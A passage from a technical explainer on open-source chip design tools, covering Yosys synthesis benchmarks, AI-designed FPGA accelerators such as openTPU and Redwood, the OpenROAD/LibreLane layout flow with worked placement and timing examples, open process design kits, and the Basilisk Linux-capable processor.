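| The same 22 | Virtex UltraScale | 5% longer | 9% more |
| 6 designs from a 2015 comparison | Artix-7 | 10% longer | 4% fewer |
| 18 designs from the OpenCores library | Both | 15–25% longer | 15–25% more |

On the least favourable set, a circuit that would run at 200 MHz when synthesised with Vivado would run at about 160 to 174 MHz when synthesised with Yosys. Yosys took about a third as long as Vivado to do the synthesis.

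Barzen and colleagues conclude that open synthesis is now competitive with the best proprietary tools. The VTR results support this and show a large improvement over the older method, which produced 30 percent longer paths and used 81 percent more lookup tables on the same benchmarks. But academic developers have tuned their tools on the VTR designs for years, so the OpenCores designs, which come from many independent authors, are probably a better guide to what an ordinary user would see.

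Barzen and colleagues left out four of the 26 designs in the VTR set. Two were too simple to show a difference, one had a fault in its source code, and the fourth synthesised well but had too many source errors to verify in a simulator. For three of the remaining 22, they had to switch off an optimisation of the multiplier blocks because of a bug. They tested two of the circuits for correctness with 100,000 random inputs each.

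The result on the UltraScale chip was probably weaker because Yosys optimised the circuit with delays from an older manufacturing process. ABC9 had realistic delay figures only for the 7-series. A documentation project that publishes delays as well as the bitstream format could fix this.

None of these measurements covers nextpnr. In the 2015 comparison, Eddie Hung found that open packing, placement and routing added 25 percentage points to the delay gap, compared with 31 points for synthesis. Both sets of tools have changed since then, and published comparisons of nextpnr's placement and routing with Vivado's on 7-series chips seem to be scarce. Anyone with the chips' software installed could make such a comparison with fpga-tool-perf, a public test program that can run the same designs through both, according to its instructions on Ecosyste.ms. Circuits built with the complete open flow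 will probably be slower than these figures suggest, by an unknown amount.

### The chips that data centres use

Four recent families account for most of the FPGAs in data centres: AMD's UltraScale+ and the newer Versal, and Altera's equivalents, Stratix 10 and the newer Agilex. Amazon rents out UltraScale+ chips through its cloud service, and AMD sells them on its Alveo accelerator cards. Microsoft used Stratix 10 to speed up its AI services. All four families have much faster transceivers than the 7-series.

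UltraScale+ is the most important of these for running AI models on FPGAs, at least in published research. *Hummingbird* (2025) notes that earlier attempts to run language models on FPGAs mainly used large, expensive chips of the kind found in the cloud. Its accelerator runs LLaMA3-8B, a model with eight billion parameters, on the cheaper KV260 and ZCU104 boards, which also carry UltraScale+ chips.

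Project U-Ray is F4PGA's unfinished attempt to document this family. F4PGA planned to start with chips that Vivado's free edition supports, so that anyone could contribute. The ZU3EG, a small chip that comes on a $249 board, is the only part on the project's list without a question mark. For the Virtex UltraScale+, the line used in data centres, the list has one tentative entry, the large XCVU13P chip, and no boards.

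Users can already place and route designs for UltraScale+ chips with nextpnr, an open tool. The instructions for its Xilinx version, reproduced on Ecosyste.ms, include the steps for exporting the necessary chip description from RapidWright. The vendor's program still has to write the bitstream, as with NanoXplore's chips, but AMD didn't have to agree to this arrangement because RapidWright was already public.

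No public bit database seems to exist for Versal, Agilex or Stratix 10, and Bodenmann's list includes none of them. The Mistral project covers Altera's Cyclone V, a mid-range family from the early 2010s. Even a published format would not be enough to configure a chip that accepts only signed bitstreams.

### openTPU: a language model on a Kintex-7

In October 2026, a developer who posts as FeSens released openTPU, an AI accelerator designed by AI agents. FeSens's *openTPU* describes a single repository that contains the circuit description, instruction set, simulator, compiler and a tool for measuring performance. The project is unrelated to an older OpenTPU, a Python simulation of Google's AI chip. Harvard Library Innovation Lab's *an open hardware tpu on your desk* (2026) describes an experiment with the older project.

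The new openTPU runs on a plug-in card made by Inspur, with two channels of DDR3 memory and a Kintex-7 480T, the largest chip on openXC7's list. *AIが自分のための推論チップを作るまで* (technews, 2026) reports these speeds for generating text. A token is a piece of text, on average a little shorter than a word.

| Model | Parameters | Tokens per second, 8-bit weights | Tokens per second, mostly 4-bit weights |
|---|---|---|---|
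| LFM2.5-230M | 0.23 billion | 59.0 | 85.8 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.6 billion | 21.6 | – |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 2 billion | 8.0 | 12.1 |
| LFM2-2.6B | 2.6 billion | 6.1 | – |
| SmolLM3-3B | 3 billion | 5.0 | – |
| Phi-4-mini | 3.8 billion | 4.0 | – |

Five tokens per second is about as fast as a person reads. The card's output matched the simulator's bit for bit, which is good evidence that the hardware computes what the agents intended.

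Memory bandwidth limits how fast the card generates text. To produce one token, the card has to read nearly all the model's weights, and with 8-bit weights each parameter takes one byte. For Phi-4-mini, that is about 3.8 gigabytes per token, or about 15 gigabytes per second at 4.0 tokens per second. The rate is 15 gigabytes per second for SmolLM3-3B and about 16 for LFM2-2.6B and Qwen3.5-2B. According to technews, generating text uses 82 to 94 percent of the available memory bandwidth. Smaller weights therefore increase the speed, as the last column shows, while faster arithmetic would hardly help.

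The card has only 4 gigabytes of memory, but it can also run some models that don't fit in it. A mixture-of-experts model uses a small part of its weights for each token, so the host computer can keep the weights in its own storage and send the card the parts it needs. This way, the card runs Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, which has 35 billion parameters, at 3.95 tokens per second.

technews does not name the software that wrote openTPU's bitstream. The most likely answer is Vivado. The design needs a DDR3 memory controller and a PCI Express link, and Vivado supplies both as ready-made blocks, while transceivers, which PCI Express requires, were still a development goal for openXC7 in its last grant. Another AI accelerator for the same chip, in Chisel NPU's *FPGA Verification Platform*, uses Vivado project files. If openTPU did too, then it is an open-source design that depends on closed software, and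 anyone who changes the circuit has to go back to AMD's program to load the new version.

Building openTPU with openXC7 would be worth trying. The chip is on the list, the source code is public, and the simulator would reveal any error. Success would be the first strong evidence that the open flow can handle a useful AI accelerator on a large chip.

### Redwood: a similar project on a newer chip

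Architect Labs, a start-up, announced a more ambitious accelerator, Redwood, a month earlier. Two human architects wrote the specification, and the company's AI system produced the circuit description, tests, firmware and drivers in under two weeks, according to 凤凰网's *一颗完全由AI设计的芯片，全球首款* (2026). A small version, Redwood Nano, runs Qwen and other openly available models on an AMD Versal at 250 MHz.

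Redwood depends on commercial software for at least two steps. Architect Labs verified the circuit with commercial design tools as well as its own, and AMD's software must have produced the configuration file, since no open tool can configure a Versal. The commercial tools also limit how fast the AI system can work. Architect Labs can regenerate, test and reload the hardware within 48 hours of a change to the specification, except for runs on the whole system, which have to wait for the design tools to finish.

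The company also compares Redwood with Nvidia's Jetson Orin Nano, a small computer for robots and drones. It expects Redwood to have 1.75 times the Jetson's throughput for about half the power if Samsung makes the chip on its 8-nanometre process. Samsung has not made the chip, and the company extrapolated these figures from measurements on the FPGA. *Redwood tests AI-designed silicon* (Peddie, 2026) calls the project "a prototype and a projection".

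### How much AI computing can a documented FPGA do?

A rough upper limit for the Kintex-7 480T comes from its multipliers. The chip has 1,920 DSP blocks, each of which can do one multiplication and one addition per clock tick. In the middle speed grade, the blocks can run at up to about 650 MHz:

1,920 blocks × 650 million ticks per second × 2 operations ≈ 2.5 trillion operations per second

Nvidia rates its B200, a Blackwell-generation accelerator, at about 4,500 trillion 8-bit operations per second, which is 1,800 times as many. The newest accelerators are probably faster still, since Tom's Hardware's *Hot Chips 2026* reports gains in efficiency and throughput over Blackwell for OpenAI's Jalapeño.

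The limit is generous because real designs rarely reach the top speed of the blocks. At Redwood Nano's 250 MHz, the Kintex would manage 0.96 trillion operations per second, and the gap would grow to a factor of about 4,700. A designer might raise the limit by fitting two 8-bit multiplications into one block or building extra multipliers from lookup tables. Either could shrink the gap by a factor of two or so, which would still leave it at several hundred at best.

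The gap in memory bandwidth is somewhat smaller. The B200 can read about 8,000 gigabytes per second, roughly 500 times the 15 that openTPU achieves. Bandwidth is the better comparison for a single user, because it limits how fast one conversation runs. Arithmetic speed matters more in data centres, which serve many users at once and use each weight for all of them every time they read it. By either measure, replacing one B200 would take hundreds or thousands of these cards, not counting the links between them.

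Documenting UltraScale+ would narrow the gap but not close it. The XCVU13P, the large chip on Project U-Ray's list, has 12,288 DSP blocks that can run at about 775 MHz in the middle speed grade. The same calculation gives 19 trillion operations per second, about 1/240 of a B200's rate.

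## How do OpenROAD and OpenLane turn a design into a chip layout?

OpenROAD is a group of open-source programs that turn a netlist into a chip layout. OpenLane and its successor, LibreLane, run OpenROAD together with the other programs that a complete flow needs. Unlike nextpnr, which chooses among an FPGA's existing wires, OpenROAD draws every wire. Two wires that run too close together may merge when the chip is made, and a very small piece of metal may not print at all, so each factory has design rules that set the smallest widths, gaps and areas it accepts.

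The table follows the order in OpenLane's documentation. Timing analysis also runs earlier, straight after synthesis.

| Stage | Open tool | What it computes |
|---|---|---|
| Synthesis | Yosys, ABC | A netlist of standard cells |
| Floorplan | OpenROAD | The chip's outline, rows for cells, pin positions |
| Power grid | pdngen | Metal wiring that supplies every cell |
| Global placement | RePlAce | A rough position for each cell |
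| Gate resizing | Resizer | Stronger or weaker gates, extra buffers |
| Detailed placement | OpenDP | A legal position for each cell |
| Clock tree | TritonCTS | Wires and buffers that distribute the clock |
| Global routing | FastRoute | A rough path for each connection |
| Detailed routing | TritonRoute | The exact shape of each wire |
| Extraction | OpenRCX | The resistance and capacitance of each wire |
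| Timing analysis | OpenSTA | Whether each signal arrives in time |
| Writing the layout | Magic, KLayout | The GDSII file |
| Rule check | Magic, KLayout | Shapes that break a design rule |
| Comparison with the netlist | Netgen | Differences between the drawn and intended circuits |

OpenROAD handles every step from floorplanning to extraction. In 2019 its parts were separate programs that passed files to one another, but since version 1.0, in 2020, they have worked on one shared database, OpenDB. Kahng and Spyrou explain in *The OpenROAD Project* that when one part of the tool swaps a gate or moves a cell, the change is immediately available to the timing engine, so OpenROAD can try thousands of small changes per second.

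### Synthesis, floorplan and power grid

Yosys runs most of the same passes as for an FPGA, but ABC ends by choosing standard cells from the factory's library instead of filling lookup tables. LibreLane can try nine different ABC scripts on the same design. In an example from LibreLane's *Built-in Flows and their Configuration Variables*, the smallest result covers 88,352 square micrometres and the largest 110,656. The largest came from a script meant to save area, so it is worth trying several.

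During floorplanning, OpenROAD sets the outline of the chip and fills the middle with horizontal rows, each as high as a standard cell. It also defines tracks, the evenly spaced lines that wires will follow, and positions the pins and any macros, which are large ready-made blocks such as memories.

The next step is to design the power grid. Metal resists current, so the voltage falls on the way to each cell, and strong currents can gradually displace the metal. *OpenLayout* describes the task as keeping both effects within limits while using as little routing space as possible. *OpenROAD*, the project's founding paper by Ajayi, Blaauw and colleagues, describes a method that divides the chip into regions and chooses a ready-made piece of grid for each. The pieces obey the design rules and fit together at the edges, so any combination is legal.

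In that early version, users had to write the relevant rules into configuration files by hand because, according to Ajayi and colleagues, academic developers could not see the factories' complete, unencrypted data.

### Placement as an electrostatic problem

RePlAce, OpenROAD's global placer, lets cells overlap at first and then pushes them apart as if they were electric charges. It builds on an earlier method called ePlace, and minimises one quantity:

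f(v) = W(v) + λN(v)

- v is the list of all cell positions.
- W(v) is the estimated total wire length.
- N(v) is the density penalty, which is high when cells crowd together.
- λ sets how much crowding matters compared with wire length.

The placer improves v by following the slope of f, so W has to change smoothly. Half-perimeter wire length doesn't, because it depends only on the outermost cells of each net and its slope jumps when a different cell becomes the outermost. *ePlace-3D* (2015), which extends the method to stacked chips, therefore uses a weighted average. For the horizontal length of one net, with cells at positions xᵢ, the formula is:

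W = Σxᵢe^(xᵢ/γ) / Σe^(xᵢ/γ) − Σxᵢe^(−xᵢ/γ) / Σe^(−xᵢ/γ)

The left-hand fraction is an average that gives the rightmost cells most of the weight, so it comes close to the highest position. The right-hand fraction comes close to the lowest in the same way. γ controls how close the fractions come to these positions. For three cells at positions 2, 4 and 5, the true length is 3. The formula gives 2.28 with γ = 1 and 2.83 with γ = 0.5.

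Wire length alone would pull all the cells into a heap, and the density penalty prevents this. Each cell has a positive charge proportional to its area, as *Accelerating Electrostatics-based Global Placement with Enhanced FFT Computation* (2025) explains. The placer divides the chip into small bins and calculates ρ, the area of the cells in each bin as a fraction of the bin's own area. It then solves Poisson's equation, which physicists use to find the electric potential φ around a set of charges:

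∇²φ = −(ρ − ρₜ)

Here ρₜ is the target density, and ∇²φ measures how sharply the potential curves at each point. The electric field, E = −∇φ, points from high potential to low, and the force on a cell with charge q is qE. The density penalty is the potential energy of the whole system, N = ½Σqᵢφᵢ, which is lowest when the cells are evenly spread.

A row of four bins, with invented values, shows the effect. In one dimension, the field increases across each bin by the bin's density minus the target density, and a positive field pushes cells to the right.

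| | Bin 1 | Bin 2 | Bin 3 | Bin 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Density | 1.5 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Difference from the target, 0.7 | +0.8 | +0.2 | −0.4 | −0.6 |
| Field at the bin's right edge | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0 |

Bin 3 is below the target density, but its cells also move right, which makes room for those coming from bins 1 and 2. A rule based only on each bin's own density would leave bin 3's cells in the way.

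The weight λ starts small, according to *Escaping Local Optima in Global Placement* (2024). Cells first gather where their wires are short, then spread out as λ rises. The placer stops when the overflow, the share of the total cell area that lies above the target density, falls below a set limit. In the example, bins 1 and 2 exceed the target by 1.0 in total and the densities add up to 2.8, so the overflow is 36 percent.

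These calculations are fast enough for large chips because the bins form a regular grid, which lets the placer use the fast Fourier transform, a standard shortcut for such equations. *Bridging the Initialization Gap* (2025) gives the running time for M bins as about proportional to M log M, so doubling the number of bins slightly more than doubles the time. The placer moves all the cells at the same time using Nesterov's method, which follows the slope but keeps some momentum from earlier steps.

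The resulting positions are still approximate, and some cells overlap slightly. OpenDP moves each cell to a free position in a row.

### Gate resizing and the clock tree

Once the cells have rough positions, OpenROAD can estimate wire lengths and adjust the gates to match. A standard cell library contains the same gate in several strengths. A stronger version charges a long wire faster, but it uses more area and power and puts a heavier load on the gate that drives it.

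Very long wires need buffers, which are gates that repeat their input. A wire's delay is roughly half its resistance times its capacitance, and both grow with its length. A wire with 1,000 ohms of resistance and 0.2 picofarads of capacitance has a delay of 0.1 nanoseconds. A wire twice as long has 2,000 ohms and 0.4 picofarads, so its delay is 0.4 nanoseconds, four times as much. If Resizer inserts a buffer with a delay of 0.08 nanoseconds halfway along the longer wire, the total delay falls to 0.1 + 0.08 + 0.1 = 0.28 nanoseconds.

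The clock needs its own network because it has to reach every flip-flop at nearly the same moment. FPGAs come with clock wiring, but on a manufactured chip TritonCTS has to build it. In the classic layout, called an H-tree, a wire splits into the shape of a letter H, each of its four ends splits into a smaller H, and so on, so that every path has the same length. TritonCTS uses a more flexible version. It searches for the tree with the lowest estimated power that meets its targets for the clock's total delay and for skew, the difference in arrival time between flip-flops. It then groups the flip-flops and chooses positions for the buffers.

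In 2019, this step still depended on vendor software. Ajayi and colleagues expected the factory or the user to measure each new cell library once with commercial tools before TritonCTS could use it.

### Detailed routing under design rules

Routing has two stages because searching for exact wires across a whole chip would take too long. FastRoute divides the chip into coarse squares and produces route guides, which list the squares each connection will pass through, avoiding those with too little room. TritonRoute then draws the exact wires on several layers of metal, and the vias that connect the layers. In slides for a routing contest, Cadence (2018) advised following the guides as closely as possible because the earlier stage has already optimised them.

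Two signals on an FPGA conflict if they use the same wire, but on a manufactured chip they can also conflict if their wires are too close together. The required gap may depend on the nearby metal. Suppose wires must be at least 0.14 micrometres apart, or 0.28 if one of them is wider than 3 micrometres. A gap of 0.16 micrometres is then enough between two ordinary wires, but too small next to a 4-micrometre power wire. Other rules cover the ends and corners of wires and the margin of metal around a via.

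Some rules apply to finished shapes, such as a minimum area for each piece of metal. If the minimum is 0.084 square micrometres, a wire 0.14 micrometres wide must be at least 0.6 micrometres long, so a shorter stub between two vias breaks the rule even if it has plenty of space around it. The router can lengthen the stub, but this may bring it too close to something else. *CleanRoute* (2026) points out that a router can often check spacing while it builds a wire, but may need the completed shape to check minimum area.

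TritonRoute first works out how wires can reach each cell's pins without breaking the design rules. It then assigns long stretches of wire to tracks and completes an initial routing. OpenROAD's *Detailed Routing* calls the remaining stage "search and repair". *Accelerating Detailed Routing Convergence through Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Khan and Rovinski, 2025) describes a loop that resembles nextpnr's negotiated congestion. After each round, the router checks the wires against the design rules, adds a penalty to the places where they break one, and reroutes the wires there.

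Suppose the two lowest-cost paths for a connection have costs of 10 and 13. The check finds that the first path breaks a spacing rule, so the router adds 8 to its cost and moves the connection to the second. The added cost then fades. If it halves every round, the first path's cost is 14 after one round and 12 after two, at which point the router may try it again. Retrying wastes time unless the neighbouring wire that caused the problem has moved.

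OpenROAD sets four such numbers: the penalties for a likely violation, for going near an actual one, and for conflicts with fixed objects such as macro pins, and the rate at which old penalties fade. Experts chose the values, which change only with the number of rounds. Khan and Rovinski ran the router 5,782 times on 17 designs with different values and trained a model to choose them based on the state of the routing. On ten designs the model had not seen, the router finished 1.56 times as fast on average and up to 3.01 times as fast, with no more violations than before. The number of rounds fell by only 5 percent on average. Most of the gain came from removing violations earlier, which leaves less work for the later rounds. The best values looked very different from the experts', so the default settings could probably be improved a lot.

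The router has improved greatly since the project began. In a test on a 16-nanometre design, the version in the founding paper reduced spacing violations about tenfold, but no factory would have accepted the resulting layout. By 2025, OpenROAD could route every design in the 2018 contest without a violation, and all but one of those in the 2019 contest.

### One timing path, from arrival time to slack

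OpenROAD determines the final shape of each wire during routing. OpenRCX then calculates each wire's resistance, capacitance to ground and capacitance to neighbouring wires. The same wire is slower in a crowded area than in an empty one, so delay estimates made before routing can be too high or too low.

OpenSTA uses these values to add up the delays along every path between flip-flops. In an example with invented delays, the clock ticks every 2 nanoseconds and a path runs through an XOR gate and an AND gate.

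| Step | Delay (ns) | Time since the clock tick (ns) |
|---|---|---|
| Clock reaches the sending flip-flop | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Flip-flop output changes | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| Wire to the XOR gate | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| XOR gate | 0.35 | 1.15 |
| Long wire to the AND gate | 0.70 | 1.85 |
| AND gate | 0.25 | 2.10 |
| Wire to the receiving flip-flop | 0.05 | 2.15 |

The arrival time is 2.15 nanoseconds. The deadline, or required time, depends on when the next clock tick reaches the receiving flip-flop. Suppose the clock takes 0.20 nanoseconds to get there, and the flip-flop needs its input to be stable for 0.10 nanoseconds beforehand:

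required time = 2.00 + 0.20 − 0.10 = 2.10

slack = required time − arrival time = 2.10 − 2.15 = −0.05

The slack is negative because the signal arrives 0.05 nanoseconds too late. A stronger XOR gate might cut the combined delay of the gate and its long wire by 0.10 nanoseconds, raising the slack to +0.05. A better clock tree would also help, without changing the logic. If the clock took 0.40 nanoseconds to reach both flip-flops, the required time would be 2.30 and the slack +0.15.

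A signal can also arrive too early. If two flip-flops have almost no logic between them, a new value may reach the receiving one before it has finished storing the old one. OpenSTA checks for this separately. Slowing the clock on a finished chip can fix a late signal but not an early one, because the same clock tick triggers both the sending of the new value and the storing of the old one. OpenROAD fixes early signals by adding buffers to delay them. LibreLane also repeats the analysis for several "corners", which are combinations of fast or slow manufacturing, temperature and voltage.

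Both analysis programs have commercial origins. Parallax had sold OpenSTA's timing engine for nearly two decades, and more than a dozen other companies had built it into their tools, before its source code became public in 2018. OpenRCX came from Athena Design Systems, a start-up of the mid-2000s. Kahng and Spyrou compared the two programs with a commercial flow on an image-compression circuit in a 12-nanometre process. The results correlated well, though OpenROAD tended to report less slack. Underestimating slack is safer than overestimating it, but it can make the tool use extra area and power on paths that were already fast enough.

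### Checking the finished drawing

OpenROAD determines where the standard cells go and how wires connect them. Two older layout programs, Magic and KLayout, then add the cells' detailed shapes and write the complete layout as a GDSII file. LibreLane has each program write its own GDSII file and compares the two. Both programs start from the same data, so any difference points to a bug in one of them.

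Magic and KLayout then check the layout against the design rules. TritonRoute has already checked the wires it drew, but this check also covers the cells, the macros and the places where they meet. Both programs need the factory's rules in a format they can read, and not every factory provides one. *Lifetime-Aware Design for Item-Level Intelligence at the Extreme Edge* (2025) reports on a flexible chip from Pragmatic Semiconductor. OpenROAD produced the layout, but the designers had to use commercial tools for the final checks because there was no open version of the factory's rule files yet.

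A layout can obey every geometric rule and still contain the wrong circuit. For example, if the wires of two different signals touch, they form a single wider piece of metal, which may break no rule. To catch such errors, Magic identifies the devices from the shapes in the layout, traces which of them the metal connects, and writes the result as a netlist. Netgen then compares this with the netlist that the layout is supposed to implement. Engineers call this comparison LVS, for "layout versus schematic".

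### OpenLane and LibreLane

Anyone using these programs separately would have to install each one, convert files and find workable settings. Efabless, a company that helped customers get small chips made, wrote OpenLane to handle this work. *Physical Design of UET-RVMCU* (2026) describes it as a wrapper around tools from OpenROAD, YosysHQ and Open Circuit Design. The user writes one configuration file, and OpenLane runs every stage from Verilog to GDSII.

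OpenLane can turn a single block into a finished macro or assemble macros into a complete chip (Ghazy and Shalan, 2020). Efabless first used it for a family of RISC-V chips called striVe. In July 2021, Efabless (2021) announced that the OpenROAD project would adopt OpenLane as its standard flow.

OpenLane was easy to use but hard to extend. Gaber (2025), who worked on it at Efabless, describes it in *Announcing the Release of LibreLane* as a collection of scripts that changed shared settings as they ran. A wrong setting could crash the flow at an unpredictable point. Gaber and two colleagues began a rewrite in 2022 and released it quietly in February 2024 as OpenLane 2. Efabless wanted to test it on chips with strict timing requirements before recommending it to customers. The tests were finished about a year later, but Efabless ran out of money and shut down within days.

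The software survived because its licence let anyone continue developing it. Gaber took the code to the FOSSi Foundation, a non-profit for open-source chip design, and renamed it LibreLane because the developers no longer controlled the OpenLane name.

LibreLane treats a design as a "state", a record of all its current files and measurements. Each step takes one state and produces a new one without altering the old one. Users can therefore go back to any point and rerun the flow from there, or try several floorplans in parallel. Users can also replace individual steps, so one flow can combine open and vendor software. Engineers at Efabless inserted two Synopsys programs, one for synthesis and one for timing, to get slightly more performance out of their chips.

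LibreLane's *Frequently-Asked Questions (FAQ)* advises against using OpenLane for new designs, but still describes Classic, LibreLane's equivalent flow, as a beta version that needs more testing in silicon. Gaber calls Classic "battle-tested". The evidence supports a view between these two. Tiny Tapeout, a service that puts many small designs on one chip, has used Classic for every run since Tiny Tapeout 3.5, but OpenLane has a much longer history of manufactured designs.

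Version 3.0 followed in March 2026. Its main addition, according to the FOSSi Foundation (2026), is a flow for complete chips, whereas the Classic flow mostly produces blocks for someone else's chip. The new flow adds the pad ring, which holds the chip's external contacts, and the seal ring, a protective border around the edge. It also checks that metal covers the right share of each area. Designers therefore no longer have to fit their circuits into a frame prepared by another organisation.

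### A layout in 24 hours without human help

OpenROAD began in June 2018 with money from DARPA, the US military's research agency. UC San Diego (2018) announced an award of $11.3 million over four years to lead a team from six universities, with the chip companies Qualcomm and Arm. Andrew Kahng directed the project, which aimed to build a program that produces a layout within 24 hours, without human help and without making the chip slower, less power-efficient or larger.

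Normal practice was very different. Layout for one of the University of Michigan's vision chips took more than ten weeks, according to a poster from DARPA's programme. Dennis Sylvester, one of the project's leaders, said that even after the best commercial tools had finished, engineers could still have thousands of errors to fix by hand. The team planned to divide designs into small pieces, work on them in parallel on rented computers, and use machine learning to predict which settings would work. It also planned to allow fewer kinds of layout, because a tool with fewer choices is easier to automate.

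The OpenROAD Project (2022) records a layout without rule violations at 65 nanometres in 2019, and another at 12 nanometres in 2020 for BlackParrot, an open processor from the University of Washington. Improvements to the tool made the BlackParrot layout 36 percent faster within a few months.

DARPA's funding, which totaled $17.2 million, ended on 31 December 2023. Precision Innovations, a company founded by the engineer Tom Spyrou, had done most of the programming since 2019 and now sells support to commercial users. A separate non-profit, the OpenROAD Initiative, has existed since February 2023. The US National Science Foundation (NSF) is giving it a grant of $1,413,555 that runs from August 2025 to July 2027, according to the NSF's award record. The grant's annual amount is about a quarter of what DARPA spent per year, and much of it is for governance, training and software distribution.

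Companies have also started to contribute. The engineering firm Antmicro (2026) joined the Initiative in July 2026, and Google (2026) announced in August that it had joined at the highest membership level. Google said it joined partly to keep any single company from controlling the code.

UC San Diego's *Open-source Semiconductor Chip Design Tool Celebrates Success* says that the researchers achieved their goal. The claim about time is easy to believe for small designs. Gaber reports that OpenLane users could lay out a toy chip in minutes, and the routing runs in Khan and Rovinski's study took minutes to hours. But the university doesn't say how large a design the tool can finish in a day, and the time covers only the layout, not designing, testing or manufacturing the circuit.

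Once a user starts it, the flow can also produce a GDSII file without human help. However, *Using Open Source EDA Tools in ASICs for HEP* (2025), a comparison of open and commercial tools for particle-physics chips, counts how often an engineer has to change the settings and repeat place and route, which implies that the first file is not always good enough.

OpenROAD has not met its promise of no loss in quality. *Toward Sustainable and Transparent Benchmarking for Academic Physical Design Research* (2026) tested where the loss occurs by mixing open and commercial stages on an encryption circuit. When OpenROAD did only the placement, the result was similar to that of the fully commercial flow. The result was worse when OpenROAD also built the clock tree and did the routing. In separate measurements, OpenROAD was efficient up to routing but then much slower than the commercial tools. The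 circuit was an experimental design with two stacked layers, so the gap may differ on ordinary chips.

*Toward Open-Source Chiplets for HPC and AI* (2025), by the designers of Occamy, a large processor, also says that commercial tools "clearly outperform their open-source counterparts", though it expects the open ones to catch up gradually. Coding agents may speed this up. *Automated QoR improvement in OpenROAD with coding agents* (2026) describes agents that rewrite parts of OpenROAD itself to get better layouts.

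## How far do open tools reach towards a finished chip?

Before OpenROAD can lay out a chip, it needs the factory's process design kit (PDK), which typically contains:

- the design rules, in a form that a checking program can run
- device models, which are equations that predict how the factory's transistors behave
- standard cells, each with a full drawing, a simplified outline for place and route, and tables of its delay and power
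- the resistance and capacitance of each metal layer
- larger ready-made parts, such as the contacts around the chip's edge and blocks of memory

Most factories give a kit only to customers who sign a confidentiality agreement. The kit's rules and models reveal how small and how precisely the factory can build transistors, which competitors would like to know. Other companies may also own some of the cells in the kit. SkyWater, a US chip factory, has described restricted access and these agreements as a barrier for universities.

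The agreements also limit what open-source developers can share. OpenROAD's developers test the tool with confidential kits from GlobalFoundries (55 and 12 nanometres), Intel (22 and 16) and TSMC (65). According to OpenROAD's documentation, they cannot publish the files that adapt it to these processes. Anyone who gets such a kit from the factory has to write those files again.

### The open kits

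Chipmakers name process generations by a length in nanometres (nm), which is now more a label than a measurement. The leading factories reached 130 nm in about 2001, and today's leading AI chips use processes of 5 nm and below. All the open kits from real factories describe much older processes.

Google and SkyWater released the first open-source process design kit (PDK), SKY130, in 2020, as Hackaday's *Creating a Custom ASIC with the First Open Source PDK* (2020) reported. The kit describes the 130 nm process that SkyWater already used for volume production, according to Kosier's *SKY's the Limit with the SKY130 Open-Source PDK*. GlobalFoundries, the German research institute IHP and the Chinese factory ICsprout have since released open kits too.

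| Kit | Factory and process | Use in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| SKY130 | SkyWater, 130 nm | Three Tiny Tapeout runs |
| GF180MCU | GlobalFoundries, 180 nm | Two Tiny Tapeout runs, and wafer.space runs |
| SG13G2 | IHP, 130 nm | Two Tiny Tapeout runs |
| ICsprout 55 | ICsprout, 55 nm | Small test runs only |

The Tiny Tapeout entries come from the chip list in Tiny Tapeout's *FOSSCOMM 2026* (2026). FOSSi Foundation's *El Correo Libre Issue 93* (2026) reports that by the end of 2025 the service had put more than a thousand designs on 12 chips from three factories, and that one of the chips had reached orbit on a Hungarian satellite.

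Prices are low enough for individuals to have chips made. wafer.space, which sells space on GlobalFoundries' 180 nm process, offered early buyers in its third run 1,000 copies of a small chip for $2,000. IHP's basic offer is 20 chips after about eight months, or six months for a simpler version of the process (Grabinski, 2025, *Low Cost Open Source MPW Access with IHP 130nm BiCMOS OpenPDK*). The designs vary widely, and the first wafer.space run included a replica of the Z80 processor, an eight-core generator of chess moves and a small FPGA (FOSSi Foundation, 2026).

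Progress towards newer processes has been slow. Google's list of its open kits still marks one for SkyWater's 90 nm process as "work in progress". ICsprout, which the Zhejiang provincial government and Zhejiang University founded in 2021, released its 55 nm kit in October 2025. ICsprout says it developed its own kit mainly to lower costs for local users and to be independent of "overseas open-source tapeout policies". The Apache licence lets anyone modify the kit and use it commercially.

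ICsprout's 55nm design kit was incomplete at its release. *ICsprout 55nm Open Source PDK Officially Released!* (2025), by ECOS Team, the Chinese Academy of Sciences group that helps to maintain the kit, lists only standard cells, contact cells and the files for place and route. Because the kit left out the detailed drawings of the cells, a designer could place and route a circuit, but someone with access to those drawings had to complete the layout. ICsprout calls the kit a preview, forbids its use for commercial mass production, and expects to support only small test runs for teaching and research for the foreseeable future.

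### Basilisk, a processor that runs Linux

Most chips from open flows are small. Basilisk, by ETH Zurich and the University of Bologna, is a much harder test of these flows because it can run the full Linux operating system. Its circuit description, tools and process design kit are all open. In November 2026, *Acceleration of Sparse and Irregular Workloads through Energy-Efficient Stream Extensions* still described it as the largest such design.

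*Basilisk* (Sauter, Benz and colleagues, 2025) describes a 64-bit RISC-V processor with a memory controller, USB ports and a video output. The chip covers 34 square millimetres in IHP's 130 nm process. Its size is 2.7 million gate equivalents, of which standard cells account for 1.1 million. One gate equivalent is the area of the smallest two-input NAND gate.

The same group had already made an earlier version, Iguana, with commercial tools, and had published an unfinished open flow for it. That flow produced a large, slow circuit. The group could have simplified the circuit to suit the tools, but chose to improve the tools. Sauter, Benz and colleagues (2024), in *Insights from Basilisk*, give the results of each change to synthesis:

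| Flow | Logic area (million gate equivalents) | Estimated clock (MHz) | Gates in the longest path | Synthesis time (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1.8 | 33 | 182 | 5.4 |
| With simpler selection circuits | 1.4 | 37 | 149 | 2.8 |
| With new ABC scripts | 1.1 | 71 | 54 | 2.2 |
| With hand-optimised arithmetic | 1.1 | 77 | 51 | 2.2 |

The first change fixed the circuit Yosys builds to pick one entry from a list. Suppose a list has eight entries of 9 bits, which start at bits 0, 9, 18 and so on up to 63. Yosys used to build a shifter that could move the data by any distance from 0 to 63 bits, which requires six stages that shift by 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32. The new pass pads each entry to 16 bits, so the entries start at multiples of 16, up to 112. The shifter then needs only the stages for 16, 32 and 64, and Yosys removes the other stages and the padding.

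The second change gave the largest gain in speed. ABC now uses a library of the best known circuits for small functions of up to six inputs. It divides the netlist into pieces of that size, looks each one up, substitutes a better version if the library has one, and repeats this ten to twenty times. The group also found that Yosys had been calling ABC without two settings it needed to read the factory's delay tables, so ABC had treated every gate as equally slow.

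The last change targeted the longest path, which ran through the floating-point unit and contained a multiplier for two 53-bit numbers, followed by two additions. Yosys built every adder in the same style, whatever the timing required, so the group supplied a library of hand-optimised designs.

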